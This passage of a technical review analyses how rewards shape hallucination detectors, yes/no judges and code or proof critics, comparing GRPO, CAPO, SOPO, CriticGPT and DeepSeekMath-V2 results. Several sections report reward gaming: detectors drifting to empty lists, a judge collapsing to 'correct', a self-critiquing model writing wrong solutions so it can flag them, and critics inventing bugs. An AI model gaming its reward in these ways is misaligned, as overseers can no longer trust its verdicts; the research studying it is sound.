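| Articles from data | 69% | 51.5 | 48.8 | 54.9 | 56.3 | 60.4 |

GRPO ended with lower recall than supervised training only on articles written from data. Most of those texts contain a fault, so a surplus of clean texts is an unlikely cause. CAPO also made most of its F1 gain on these articles, while plain GRPO scored slightly higher on summaries. With a 14-billion-parameter model, CAPO reached an average F1 of 58.3, compared with 55.4 for supervised training, but the results include no plain GRPO model of that size.

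The task itself does not always lead models to mark too little. Without training on it, GPT-5 had a precision of 30.0% and a recall of 71.2%, so it marked more than twice as much text as the annotators. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, had a precision of 53.3% and a recall of 9.0%, so it marked about a sixth as much text as the annotators.

### Whether a smaller reward is enough

Su and colleagues also tried three rewards for a correct empty list, without dividing by the standard deviation.

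| Reward for a correct empty list | F1 | Precision | Recall | Characters marked per 100 that annotators marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1 | 64.1 | 45.8 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 54.7 | 62.2 | 49.4 | 79 |
| 0.1 | 52.5 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 98 |

According to the paper's text, a larger reward raises recall and lowers precision, but its figures show the opposite. The figures agree with the payoff formula, which puts the threshold for listing something at 67%, 50% and 17% for the three rewards when lists earn an average F1 of 0.5 on faulty texts.

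With a reward of 0.5, rescaling gave an F1 of 54.7, slightly above standard GRPO's 54.2 and 1.2 points below CAPO's. The paper's conclusion that rescaling performs worse than standard GRPO and can't solve the problem is too strong. Three settings are also too few to find the best one. Removing the division changes how much weight each prompt gets in training, so the remaining gap to CAPO may not come from the balance between clean and faulty texts.

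With a reward of 0.1, the detector marked almost exactly as much text as the annotators did, but more of what it marked was wrong, and it had the lowest F1 of the three.

### A second test, with a teacher

Dong and colleagues, at the company Patsnap, trained a different model on the same data, with the same F1 reward for each answer. They focused more on another consequence of hard spans, which is that every rollout in some groups earns zero. Their method, SOPO (Socratic Guided Policy Optimization), adds hints from a teacher model during training.

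1. The student, a model with 4 billion parameters, reasons about a text and lists the unsupported passages.
2. If the list earns less than 0.6, there is a 60% chance that the teacher, a model with 80 billion parameters, responds. The teacher sees the correct answer but has instructions not to reveal it. It points to the first faulty step in the student's reasoning and asks a guiding question.
3. The student tries again, for up to six turns in all.
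4. The reward is the average over all turns, reduced by 20% for each turn after the first.

Dong and colleagues average the reward over turns because a model rewarded only for its last answer could start with an empty list just to get a hint. Suppose the model returns an empty list for a faulty text and scores 0, then receives a hint and scores 0.8. The average is 0.4, and the reduction for the second turn lowers it to 0.32. A first answer that scored 0.65 would have ended the exchange with a reward of 0.65.

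The averaging also changes the reward for errors. If the student flags a clean text and withdraws the flag after a hint, the exchange earns a reward of 0.4, whereas the same false alarm earns no reward under plain GRPO.

The student runs alone at test time. Dong and colleagues trained their GRPO, CAPO and SOPO models from the same supervised checkpoint. They report scores for marked text and for the simpler task of deciding whether an answer contains any hallucination. The last two columns again show recall divided by precision.

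| Training | Span F1 | Span precision | Span recall | Characters marked per 100 that annotators marked | Answers flagged per 100 faulty answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 58.7 | 57.5 | 59.9 | 104 | 103 |
| GRPO | 60.2 | 66.4 | 55.1 | 83 | 92 |
| CAPO | 60.4 | 62.2 | 58.7 | 94 | 102 |
| SOPO | 63.3 | 67.3 | 59.8 | 89 | 93 |

A detector can mark less text by choosing shorter passages or by returning an empty list more often. The GRPO model did at least the second, flagging 80.5% of the faulty answers, compared with 86.0% for the supervised model. Su and colleagues' explanation predicts this increase in empty lists.

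CAPO again raised recall, from 55.1% to 58.7%, which supports the idea that the weight on clean texts affects how much a detector flags. But precision fell by 4.2 points, so F1 rose by only 0.2. When Dong and colleagues ran each model ten times on the test set, CAPO's average lead over GRPO was 0.3 points, compared with 1.7 in the original experiment. CAPO made the detector flag more in both experiments, but it clearly improved the overall score only in the first.

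SOPO raised span recall to 59.8% without flagging many more answers than GRPO did. It caught 81.9% of the faulty answers, only 1.4 points more than GRPO. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the student getting better at locating faults within the answers it flags. CAPO instead reduces the student's incentive to flag nothing.

This experiment did not reproduce the pattern across tasks that Su and colleagues found. The GRPO model lost the most recall on question answering, where it reached 56.1%, compared with 67.4% for the supervised model. On articles written from data, the only task where Su and colleagues had seen a loss, the two models' recall differed by 0.6 points.

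### What the teacher contributes

Dong and colleagues varied the feedback while keeping the F1 reward for each answer.

| Feedback | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis and guiding question | 63.3 | 67.3 | 59.8 |
| Guiding question only | 62.3 | 68.3 | 57.2 |
| Analysis and question that may reveal facts from the answer | 61.7 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| Short instruction to check again | 60.8 | 64.4 | 57.6 |
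| Analysis only | 59.5 | 64.6 | 55.2 |

With analysis alone, recall was about the same as under plain GRPO. Recall varied by nearly five points between kinds of feedback, about as much as the gap between GRPO and the supervised model. Recall therefore depends on both the F1 formula and the answers the student produces during training.

The teacher does not have to be much stronger than the student. A teacher with 4 billion parameters still gave an F1 of 62.2. A student trained by supervised learning on the large teacher's written explanations reached an F1 of only 50.1.

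SOPO's effect on recall depended on the size of the student model. It raised recall from 51.0% to 54.5% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but lowered it from 58.0% to 56.5% for one with 8 billion. The larger model's precision rose by 2.7 points as its recall fell, so it flagged less than it had under GRPO.

Over ten test runs per model, SOPO led GRPO by 3.9 points of F1, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 6.6. This interval covers only part of the possible error, because Dong and colleagues selected those runs by their F1 scores and did not repeat the training with different random seeds. Chance differences between training runs could account for some of the gaps in recall, especially the smaller ones.

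The comparison between GRPO and CAPO comes closest to isolating the effect of the weight on clean texts, because the two methods differ only in that factor. SOPO doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because it also adds a teacher, gives the student several attempts and averages their scores.

Dong and colleagues also raise a mathematical objection to CAPO, but it does not apply. GRPO standardizes advantages so that they average zero within each group, and they argue that scaling them afterwards breaks this property and destabilizes training. As evidence, they applied their own reduction for extra turns after standardization, and the reward dropped sharply around step 100. But that reduction differs between rollouts in the same group, whereas CAPO multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same number, so their average stays at zero.

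### Adding a reward for location to a reward for the verdict

A third RAGTruth experiment tests more directly how a span reward affects the flag rate. *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, trained at Huawei, that first decides whether an answer contains a hallucination and then lists the unsupported passages. The reward is 0 for output in the wrong format, 1 for a wrong verdict in the right format, and 1 plus the F1 of the listed passages for a correct verdict.

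A detector that correctly flags a faulty answer but marks the wrong passages therefore earns barely more than one that misses the fault. If an empty list on a clean answer counts as an F1 of 1, correctly flagging nothing always earns the maximum reward of 2. The detector then has the same incentive to flag nothing as under the reward of Su and colleagues.

Yu and colleagues also trained a version with a reward for the verdict alone, to see what the F1 term added. All the models in the table have 4 billion parameters.

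| Training | Precision on answers | Recall on answers | Answers flagged per 100 faulty answers | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 69 | 80.7 | 116 | 37.3 |
| Supervised | 81.0 | 56.2 | 69 | 44.6 |
| Reward for the verdict | 82.7 | 72.7 | 88 | 44.4 |
| Reward for verdict and spans | 85.9 | 71.6 | 83 | 50.4 |

(The paper gives the untrained model's precision as 60.9%, but that does not fit its reported recall and F1, which imply about 69%.)

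Adding the span reward lowered recall on all three tasks, from 69.4% to 65.0% on question answering, from 62.3% to 60.8% on summaries, and by only 0.1 points on articles written from data. This drop fits the explanation that hard spans make flagging less rewarding, but the overall loss of 1.1 points is small enough to be chance. Span F1 rose by six points at the same time.

Most of the fall in the flag rate had another cause, since training on the verdict alone had already cut it from 116 flagged answers per 100 faulty ones to 88. The supervised model flagged even fewer. Yu and colleagues trained the detector on summaries and question answering, where roughly two in three RAGTruth answers are clean, and this may have made it flag less often whatever the reward. The supervised model did worst on articles written from data, which were absent from its training, and caught only 52.3% of the faulty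 ones.

### Rewarding coverage and the number of spans

In *HalluScope*, the detector reads an image, a question and a model's answer, and marks the wrong passages in the answer. It also assigns each marked passage one of 12 error types, such as a wrong colour or a calculation error. The researchers trained the detector with supervised learning and then with GRPO.

For detection, a program pairs the predicted spans with the true ones. It measures how much each pair overlaps, adds up the overlaps and divides by the number of true spans. A missed span adds nothing to the total, so this part measures coverage. The program then multiplies the result by

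exp(−(n − m)² / m),

where n is the number of predicted spans and m the number of true ones. This factor is 1 when the numbers match and falls as they move apart.

The reward favours marking too much over marking too little because it penalizes missed spans twice, through both coverage and the count factor. Suppose an answer has four wrong passages. A detector that perfectly marks only two of them has a coverage of 0.5 and a count factor of 0.37, so its reward is 0.18. A detector that perfectly marks all four but adds two false alarms has full coverage and the same count factor, so its reward is 0.37.

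Both parts would be undefined for an answer without errors, because m would be zero. This never happens in training because every answer contains errors, which the researchers either inserted or found already there and labelled. Each answer has about five wrong passages on average. An empty list therefore never earns a reward, so the incentive to flag nothing that Su and colleagues describe can't arise. But the detector is also never trained to leave an error-free answer unflagged.

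On MHALO, a test of hallucination detection in answers about images, the 8-billion-parameter detector reached an F1 of 64.0, compared with 36.9 for the untrained model, under a measure that gives credit for partial overlap. The gain comes from supervised training, new data and reinforcement learning together. The results for these tests include only F1 scores, not precision and recall, so they don't show whether the detector marks too much or too little.

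In one of several ablations that change the reward, the researchers averaged coverage and the count factor instead of multiplying them. The average would give a reward of 0.5 for the right number of spans even if they were all in the wrong places. F1 on MHALO fell from 64.0 to 62.7 with this change, but only from 57.6 to 57.4 under a stricter measure that requires at least 50% overlap.

Differences of this size are hard to interpret. The full reward combines the detection score with a score for naming the right type, and the researchers tried four weights for the type score. As the weight rose from 0.1 to 0.7, the F1 on MHALO was 62.0, 64.0, 62.9 and 64.9. It did not rise steadily, which suggests that a difference of a point or two may be noise.

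Removing the detection reward and keeping only the one for types had a larger effect. The type reward is the total overlap of correctly typed spans divided by the number of true spans, so it doesn't penalize false alarms. On the researchers' own classification test, pooled F1 fell from 59.6 to 40.5. Over-flagging would explain the drop, but so would misplaced spans, and the two can't be distinguished without precision and recall. When detection still made up 30% of the reward, pooled F1 was 58.9, so that share was enough to prevent most of the loss.

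Uncertain labels also make exact spans harder to predict. Three people checked 100 of the *HalluScope* test answers, and each judged the marked passages and types correct in only 76% to 80% of them, although the researchers attribute most disagreements to the types. To allow for such noise in RAGTruth's labels, Dong and colleagues ended an exchange once an answer scored above 0.6, so that the student would not keep revising to match the annotators' exact boundaries.

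## Experiments on yes/no judges with unbalanced labels or unequal rewards

A yes/no judge's flag rate depends mainly on how common each label is in the training data and on the reward for each type of correct verdict. Researchers have experimented with both. Such a judge doesn't have to mark passage boundaries, the difficulty that pushed hallucination detectors towards returning empty lists.

### Scaling the reward by the class ratio

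In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Imbalanced Classification* (2019), Lin, Chen and Qi trained small neural networks to classify images and film reviews. They used Q-learning, in which the network estimates the future reward for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest estimate. The network gained 1 point for a correct answer on a rare-class item and lost 1 for a wrong answer. On common-class items it gained or lost λ points, where λ is the number of rare items divided by the number of common ones.

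By the payoff formula, the threshold for choosing the rare class is λ / (1 + λ), which equals the share of rare items in the data. With five rare items per 100 common ones, the threshold is 4.8%. Q-learning doesn't standardize rewards within groups, so the weights keep their effect.

A pass through the data also ends as soon as the network misclassifies a rare item. Lin and colleagues expected this rule to reduce the surplus of common items among the stored examples the network learns from.

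The researchers made the data unbalanced by removing items. One dataset kept 12,500 negative reviews and between 250 and 1,250 positive ones. The most unbalanced dataset had 27 images of the digit 2 and 54,042 of other digits. They scored the networks by G-mean, the square root of the product of recall (the share of rare items classified correctly) and the share of common items classified correctly. A network that always gives the same answer has a G-mean of zero. The table shows the results for reviews.

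| Rare reviews per 100 common ones | Ordinary supervised training | Supervised, higher cost for errors on rare reviews | Supervised, threshold adjusted afterwards | Q-learning with scaled rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.548 | 0.743 | 0.678 | 0.820 |
| 5 | 0.299 | 0.696 | 0.599 | 0.781 |
| 2 | 0.034 | 0.559 | 0.355 | 0.682 |

A G-mean of 0.034 means the ordinary network found about one in every 1,000 rare reviews, if it classified nearly all common reviews correctly. Q-learning had the highest G-mean in 22 of the 23 combinations of data set and class ratio. With equal classes and equal rewards, it scored 0.864 on reviews, the same as supervised training, so its lead comes from how it handles imbalance. But the experiments don't separate the effect of the scaled rewards from that of the rule that ends a pass early.

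Lin and colleagues also tried values of λ from one-twentieth of the class ratio to 20 times the ratio, and the ratio itself worked best. This is partly because they measured performance with G-mean, which gives both classes equal importance. A developer who wants high precision would need a larger λ.

### A judge that learned to answer "correct"

Xiong and colleagues' judge faced a milder imbalance. Under its simplest labelling rule, which requires only one of the solver's 16 attempts to succeed, 70.2% of steps counted as correct for the smaller of two solvers. Under another rule, which compared the success rate after the step with the rate before it, 56.5% did. A judge that always answered "correct" would therefore get an average reward of 0.70 under the first rule and 0.57 under the second.

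Xiong and colleagues fixed this by down-sampling, or discarding steps from the larger class until both classes are the same size. With 70.2% of steps correct, this removes 58% of the correct steps and 40% of all steps.

They tested the effect on a judge with 7 billion parameters, using ProcessBench, a set of solutions to mathematics problems in which people have marked the first wrong step. The judge must find that step in a faulty solution and report no error in a correct one. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. The table shows the average results over four collections of problems.

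| Rule for calling a step correct | Training steps | Accuracy on faulty solutions | Accuracy on correct solutions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one attempt succeeds | Equal classes | 55% | 53% | 53.8 |
| | Unbalanced | 28% | 69% | 40.0 |
| Success rate relative to the previous step | Equal classes | 59% | 63% | 60.5 |
| | Unbalanced | 36% | 73% | 47.9 |
| Success rate plus a bonus for progress | Equal classes | 64% | 60% | 61.9 |
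| | Unbalanced | 38% | 70% | 49.4 |

Without balancing, the judge flagged too few solutions under every rule. Its accuracy fell by 23 to 27 points on faulty solutions and rose by 10 to 16 points on correct ones.

The payoffs alone predict a smaller change for the second rule. When 56.5% of steps are correct, a judge that maximizes accuracy should pass a step unless a judge trained on equal classes would consider it more than 56.5% likely to be wrong. That threshold is only slightly above 50%, yet accuracy on faulty solutions fell from 59% to 36%. The imbalance may have been larger in this experiment, because the 56.5% comes from the smaller solver and a better solver succeeds more often. Xiong and colleagues also report that online training strengthened the judge's bias until training became unstable and the model collapsed.

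A judge trained on equal classes but without written reasoning also scored 47.9. Xiong and colleagues describe its decline as general, but nearly all of it came from faulty solutions, where its accuracy was 40%. Its accuracy on correct solutions was 62%, almost the same as that of the judge that reasoned. The overall score doesn't distinguish this problem from that of the unbalanced judge, which became worse at finding errors but better at passing correct work.

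### When every rollout agrees

Xiong and colleagues sampled four verdicts per step. If a judge gives the same verdict 95% of the time, all four agree in 81% of groups, and GRPO assigns zero advantage to every verdict in those groups. In early experiments the verdicts became so uniform that training stalled after about 200 updates. The researchers then let an update raise an answer's probability by up to 28% instead of 20%, which kept the verdicts more varied and led to higher rewards.

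In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often rollouts agree. Their 4-billion-parameter model reads a long document, reasons about it and gives a label. After the model had learned from a larger model's explanations, they sampled eight answers for each training document.

| Task | All eight wrong | Mixed | All eight right |
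|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a contract supports a statement | 5.3% | 18.8% | 75.8% |
| Whether a conference accepted a paper | 8.6% | 21.9% | 69.5% |
| Whether a patient returned to hospital | 14.6% | 28.5% | 57.0% |

Between 71% and 81% of the documents would have contributed nothing to the first update. The proposed method, Balanced Dynamic GRPO, builds each batch in four steps.

1. It draws more documents from each class than the batch needs.
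2. The model answers each document eight times.
3. The method discards the documents on which all eight answers earn the same reward.
4. It fills the batch of 16 with equal numbers from each class, adding random documents if a class has too few left.

Zhou and colleagues found that balancing the classes was not enough on its own. Without the discarding step, the documents that still carried a signal were unevenly spread across the classes, and the model alternated between over-predicting one class and the other. The full method reached its best performance three to five times faster.

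Discarding documents without balancing the classes caused a larger problem on hospital records from the MIMIC collection. About 22% of the patients returned to hospital, but the model predicted a return for only 6%. Its macro F1 was 0.586, down from 0.620 before reinforcement learning. The balanced method reached 0.652.

The other measures can be estimated from the published scores. The estimates in the balanced model's row are based on its macro F1 and balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes), and those in the unbalanced model's row are based on its macro F1 and flag rate.

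| Detector | Flag rate | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on unbalanced batches | 6% | about 67% | about 18% | about 80% | 0.586 |
| Trained on balanced batches | about 17% | about 50% | about 40% | about 78% | 0.652 |
| Flags nobody | 0% | undefined | 0% | 78% | 0.438 |

If these estimates are right, the model that Zhou and colleagues describe as nearly collapsed was more accurate than the balanced one. The training reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the model was responding to a reward for accuracy. The balanced model was no more accurate on real patients than a detector that flags nobody, but it found more than twice as many of the patients who returned as the nearly collapsed model did.

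The contract task also had a rare class, with only 11% of the examples, but the model did slightly better without balancing (macro F1 of 0.857) than with it (0.851). The labels in that task are much easier to predict, which fits the earlier theory that a rare class does most harm when the evidence is weak. However, Zhou and colleagues trained each model only once.

Checking the models' explanations would not have revealed the under-flagging. An automatic fact-checker measured how well the patient records supported each model's reasoning, and the under-flagging model scored highest, 0.080 compared with 0.057. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the model's many negative predictions, which are easier to support.

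### Rewards of 0.6 and 0.8

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, trained a model to solve math problems and judge its own solutions. For each solution, the model sampled several critiques, each ending in a verdict of right or wrong. A correct verdict earned a reward of 0.7, and a correct solution earned 1.

Only about 10% of the solutions in this experiment were correct early in training, rising to about 45% later, so a judge could score well by calling every solution wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore kept one correct and one wrong solution for each problem and dropped problems whose solutions were all correct or all wrong. On test sets with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, the 7-billion-parameter judge was right 78.6% of the time when trained with this filter and 74.9% without it.

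They also tried changing the rewards instead of the data, dividing each reward by the share of its class. When 10% of solutions are right, recognizing a right one earns 3.5 and recognizing a wrong one earns 0.39. The judge then maximizes its expected reward by calling a solution wrong only when the probability that it is wrong exceeds 90%. This threshold equals the share of wrong solutions, as it did with the class ratio used by Lin and colleagues. Accuracy was 77.4%, between the other two results.

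Another experiment used balanced data but gave unequal rewards for the two correct verdicts. With a reward of 0.6 for recognizing a right solution and 0.8 for recognizing a wrong one, precision rose and recall fell. Swapping the rewards had the opposite effect. The paper doesn't define the positive class, but the results make sense only if it is "right". A higher reward for recognizing wrong solutions should make the judge accept fewer solutions as right, and those it accepts should be right more often. With that reward, the judge therefore flagged more solutions as wrong, with higher recall and lower precision for wrong solutions.

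The payoff formula predicts a threshold of 43% for the first pair of rewards and 57% for the second. But neither pair should have had any effect under standard GRPO, because standardization cancels the weights when the critiques of one solution form a group. Yang and colleagues say only that they calculated advantages with GRPO.

They report mixing solutions and critiques in the same group before calculating advantages, which could explain the conflict. Suppose a group contains four solutions and four critiques, half of each correct. After standardization, the advantages of a correct and an incorrect verdict differ by 1.41 if a correct verdict earns 0.6 and by 1.76 if it earns 0.8. The threshold would then be about 45%, so most of the intended shift would remain. Mixing could also explain why dividing rewards by class shares improved accuracy.

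The result could also be due to chance, since three training runs would end up in the predicted order one time in six even if the rewards had no effect. The pattern appeared on five test sets, but all five were used to test the same trained models. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that reward weights work in ordinary GRPO, where each prompt has its own group.

Yang and colleagues also added a reward for useful critiques. The model revises its solution after reading the critique, and if the revision is correct, the critique receives another 0.7 for a verdict of "wrong" or 0.1 for a verdict of "right". This extra reward doesn't depend on whether the verdict was correct, so a false alarm can now be rewarded. Suppose half of the right solutions remain right after a false alarm, all remain right after a correct verdict, and correctly flagging a wrong solution leads to a right one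 30% of the time. The average rewards are then 0.35 for a false alarm, 0.8 for passing a right solution and 0.91 for flagging a wrong one. If a missed error receives nothing, flagging gives the higher average reward whenever the chance that the solution is wrong exceeds 33%, down from 50% without the extra reward. Yang and colleagues report better accuracy with this reward, but under these assumptions it also seems to encourage flagging.

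In another run, they trained the model only on critiques of its own fresh solutions, and it began to write wrong solutions and label them all as wrong. A detector that produces its own test items can raise the base rate of errors until flagging everything is correct. Training on critiques of a fixed set of solutions avoided this, and so did training the model to solve problems at the same time.

### What balancing costs at a realistic base rate

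Balanced training data usually differ from the data the detector will run on. If a detector catches 90% of bad items and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, changing only the proportion of bad items leaves those two rates the same but changes its precision.

| Base rate | Flags per 1,000 items | Correct flags | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 450 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 260 | 180 | 69% | 0.78 |
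| 5% | 140 | 45 | 32% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 108 | 9 | 8% | 0.15 |

The detector's flag rate equals the share of bad items on balanced data, but it is nearly three times that share when only 5% of items are bad.

A developer who balances the classes also chooses an error weight, perhaps without meaning to. A detector trained for accuracy on balanced data has a threshold of 50% on those data, which corresponds to a threshold equal to the real base rate on real data. If 5% of real items are bad, balancing keeps one clean item in 19, which has the same effect on the threshold as weighting each missed bad item 19 times as heavily as a false alarm.

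GRPO's standardization also leaves this weight in place, because down-sampling changes how many groups come from each class, not the rewards within a group. That may be one reason balancing had such clear effects in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues. The correspondence isn't exact, because groups in which all rollouts agree drop out, and these may be more common in one class.

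A judge that does well on a balanced test set can still raise mostly false alarms when few solutions are wrong. Yang and colleagues' judge was correct on 78.6% of its balanced test set. If it errs equally often on right and wrong solutions, and only 5% of the solutions it checks are wrong, then 16% of its flags would be correct.

Li, Roughan and Karunarathne (2026) found a similar result with supervised learning in *A time-series classification framework for individual-level absenteeism prediction under severe class imbalance*. They predicted staff absences in simulated records where people missed 2.3% of working days. They calculated the class weight that gives both classes equal influence on the model at the start of training, and it gave the best results of the four weights they tried. The model caught 81% of absences with a balanced accuracy of 0.888, which implies that it wrongly flagged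 about 3.7% of attended days. At the simulated absence rate, only about one flag in three would be right.

That many false alarms can be acceptable in some uses. Xiong and colleagues also used their judge while the solver was working. The solver discarded any step the judge rejected and tried again, up to five times, so a false alarm added only the time needed to write another step. With one of the balanced judges, the solver's average accuracy on two test sets rose from 57.4% to 63.3%. The same false-positive rate could be unacceptable if a person has to review every flag.

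### Correcting the threshold afterwards

A developer can in principle train on balanced data and correct the probabilities later. If the detector gives an item a probability p of being bad on balanced data, and the real base rate is b, the corrected probability is

pb / [pb + (1 − p)(1 − b)].

When 5% of items are bad, a balanced probability of 95% corresponds to a real probability of 50%, so the detector must use a threshold of 95% to flag only items that are more likely bad than clean.

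In the earlier example with three groups of items, balancing changes the probabilities as follows.

| Group | Items | Probability on balanced data | Real probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong suspicion | 30 | 97% | 67% |
| Weak suspicion | 100 | 83% | 20% |
| No suspicion | 870 | 18% | 1.1% |

With a 50% threshold on the balanced probabilities, the detector flags the strong and weak groups, with 80% recall and 31% precision. Raising the threshold to 95% leaves only the strong group flagged, which lowers recall to 40% and raises precision to 67%.

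Lin and colleagues tested a related correction by training supervised networks on unbalanced data and then adjusting the threshold for the class shares. On one set of images with one rare item per 200 common ones, the adjustment raised G-mean from 0.579 to 0.901, slightly above the 0.890 of Q-learning. With only 250 rare reviews, the adjusted network reached 0.355, compared with 0.682 for Q-learning. Adjusting the threshold helps only if the network ranks items well, which it may not have learned to do from 250 rare reviews.

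Those networks gave a probability for every item, but a language model trained with a reward for correct verdicts has no incentive to do so. If an item is 83% likely to be bad, the model earns the highest average reward by flagging it every time, not 83% of the time. As training approaches that policy, items from the weak and strong groups get the same verdict in every rollout, and no threshold can separate them. Liu and colleagues ran into the same problem at Meta.

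Sampling several verdicts helps only while they still vary. If the detector flagged items as often as the balanced probabilities suggest, even requiring eight flags in eight rollouts would keep 22% of the weak group along with 81% of the strong group. Xiong and colleagues found that a majority vote over eight verdicts raised the judge's score by only 1.3 to 2.2 points. They attribute the small gain to the judge having only two possible answers.

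Setting the threshold through the training mix may be easier for such judges. To get a threshold of t below 50% on real data, the developer keeps all the bad items and a share t / (1 − t) of the clean ones. For a threshold of 25%, that means keeping one clean item in three. In the example, the training set would contain 50 bad items and about 317 clean ones, and the weak group would no longer be worth flagging. These experiments compared equal classes only with the data's original mix, so none of them tested this method.

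## Studies of critics that invent faults or stay silent

A critic that writes prose is harder to reward than a yes/no judge, because each of its complaints may be true, false or too trivial to matter. Measuring its precision requires a judgment on every complaint, and measuring its recall requires a list of every fault in the text. Usually neither is available for code or proofs that a model has just written.

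### What a planted bug can measure

One way to get a label is to edit a program so that it contains a known bug, then reward the critic for reporting that bug. This reward measures recall on the planted bug but not precision. If a critique makes ten complaints and one of them names the planted bug, its precision could be anything from 10% to 100%, depending on how many of the other nine are real.

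Long lists of complaints score best under such a reward. If each complaint has an independent 20% chance of naming the planted bug, the average reward is 0.20 for one complaint, 0.67 for five and 0.89 for ten.

With a penalty of 0.05 per complaint, the critic would stop at seven, because an eighth complaint has only a 4% chance of being the first to name the bug. But the penalty also applies to true complaints. Model-written code often contains bugs that nobody planted, and the critic would lose 0.05 for reporting one. Count penalties like those for lists of boxes don't solve this, because they need the true number of faults, and a planted bug shows only that there is at least one.

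### CriticGPT

In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that critiques computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe how they combined planted bugs with human opinions of CriticGPT's other complaints.

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had found it in a code review. They were supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
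2. The same contractors compared several critiques of the edited code. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated whether each critique named the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem. They also gave an overall rating, with instructions to favour critiques that were accurate, complete and concise.
3. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings.
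4. Reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

An invented bug could therefore lower the reward, but only if a contractor recognised it as invented. Contractors agreed more often about whether a critique named the planted bug than about whether it contained nitpicks or missed other problems. When they compared critiques of ordinary low-rated code, which had no planted bug, they often disagreed about which was better. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in tests graded by GPT-4, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that this disagreement made the reward model worse.

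Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with bugs that an earlier reviewer had found, and in over 80% on code with planted bugs. The people who wrote the human critiques had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. But CriticGPT invented bugs and raised nitpicks much more often than they did, though less often than ChatGPT. People who edited a draft from CriticGPT did so less often than CriticGPT alone, but more often than people working without it.

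In one example, the code was supposed to open files only inside a certain directory. CriticGPT correctly identified that the code checked only the start of the path, so a directory with a similar name would pass. It also flagged the code for opening files in read-only mode, and McAleese and colleagues note that it exaggerated the severity of the other issues it raised.

Reinforcement learning made the critic more cautious. On naturally occurring bugs, its critiques could be less complete than those of ChatGPT, which had received more training. McAleese and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to ChatGPT's extra training and partly to the critic trading recall for much higher precision. The critic had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT trained for a similar time. It also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, so planting affects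 which faults a critic reports as well as how many.

### A length term in the search

To get longer critiques without retraining, the researchers added a search. The program forces the critic to quote a passage of the code, which makes it write another comment. It samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and repeats this for four rounds. From the 28 critiques produced along the way, it picks the one with the highest value of

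reward model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.5 and one with four comments scores 1.1. With a modifier of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 1.7 and 1.5, so the shorter critique ranks higher. With a modifier of 0.3, they are 2.1 and 2.3, so the longer one ranks higher. The modifier works like the bonus per flag that enforces a floor on the flag rate, except that it applies after training and a developer can change it at any time.

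McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which averaged two, three, four and five quoted passages. Most of the published results used the setting that averaged four. The settings formed a trade-off curve, with more complete critiques also containing more invented bugs and nitpicks. People working with CriticGPT did better than any point on the curve for models alone, making fewer spurious complaints at the same level of completeness.

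McAleese and colleagues say that the right trade-off between inventing faults and missing real ones is "not obvious". The critic was meant to help people rate ChatGPT's answers, and those ratings would then train the next model. To find the best trade-off, OpenAI would have had to collect a separate set of ratings and train a separate model for each setting of the critic, which was too expensive.

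People who check a critic's output can also be misled. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented bugs. CriticGPT also reviewed answers, mostly not code, that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person with access to the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic probably did find real problems, but some of the gap could come from reviewers who believed a false complaint. Critiques did not significantly help in a test with objective answers, where contractors had to pick the working solution from two programs written for a coding contest.

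### A second model that checks the faults

Planted bugs are harder to use with mathematical proofs, where a fault may be a missing argument rather than a wrong line. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier at the Chinese company DeepSeek using grades from mathematicians instead. The verifier reads a proof, describes its faults and gives it a grade of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The reward for the grade is

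R_score = 1 − |verifier's grade − expert's grade|.

A second factor, R_format, is 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 otherwise. Neither factor depends on whether the reported faults are real, so a verifier that correctly graded a bad proof 0 could earn the full reward even if it described faults that didn't exist.

The remedy was a second model, called a meta-verifier, which judges whether the listed faults exist and justify the grade. Experts rated the analyses of an early verifier, and Shao and colleagues trained the meta-verifier to match those ratings. The new reward was

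R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. If every listed fault is false, the rating is 0. If some are true and some false, it is 0.5. An analysis with only true faults gets 1 unless it is badly worded or its grade doesn't fit the faults it lists, in which case it gets 0.5. The table applies these rules to a fundamentally flawed proof, assuming that the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

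| Faults listed | Verifier's grade | Reward without the check | Reward with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only real ones | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Some real, some invented | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only invented ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
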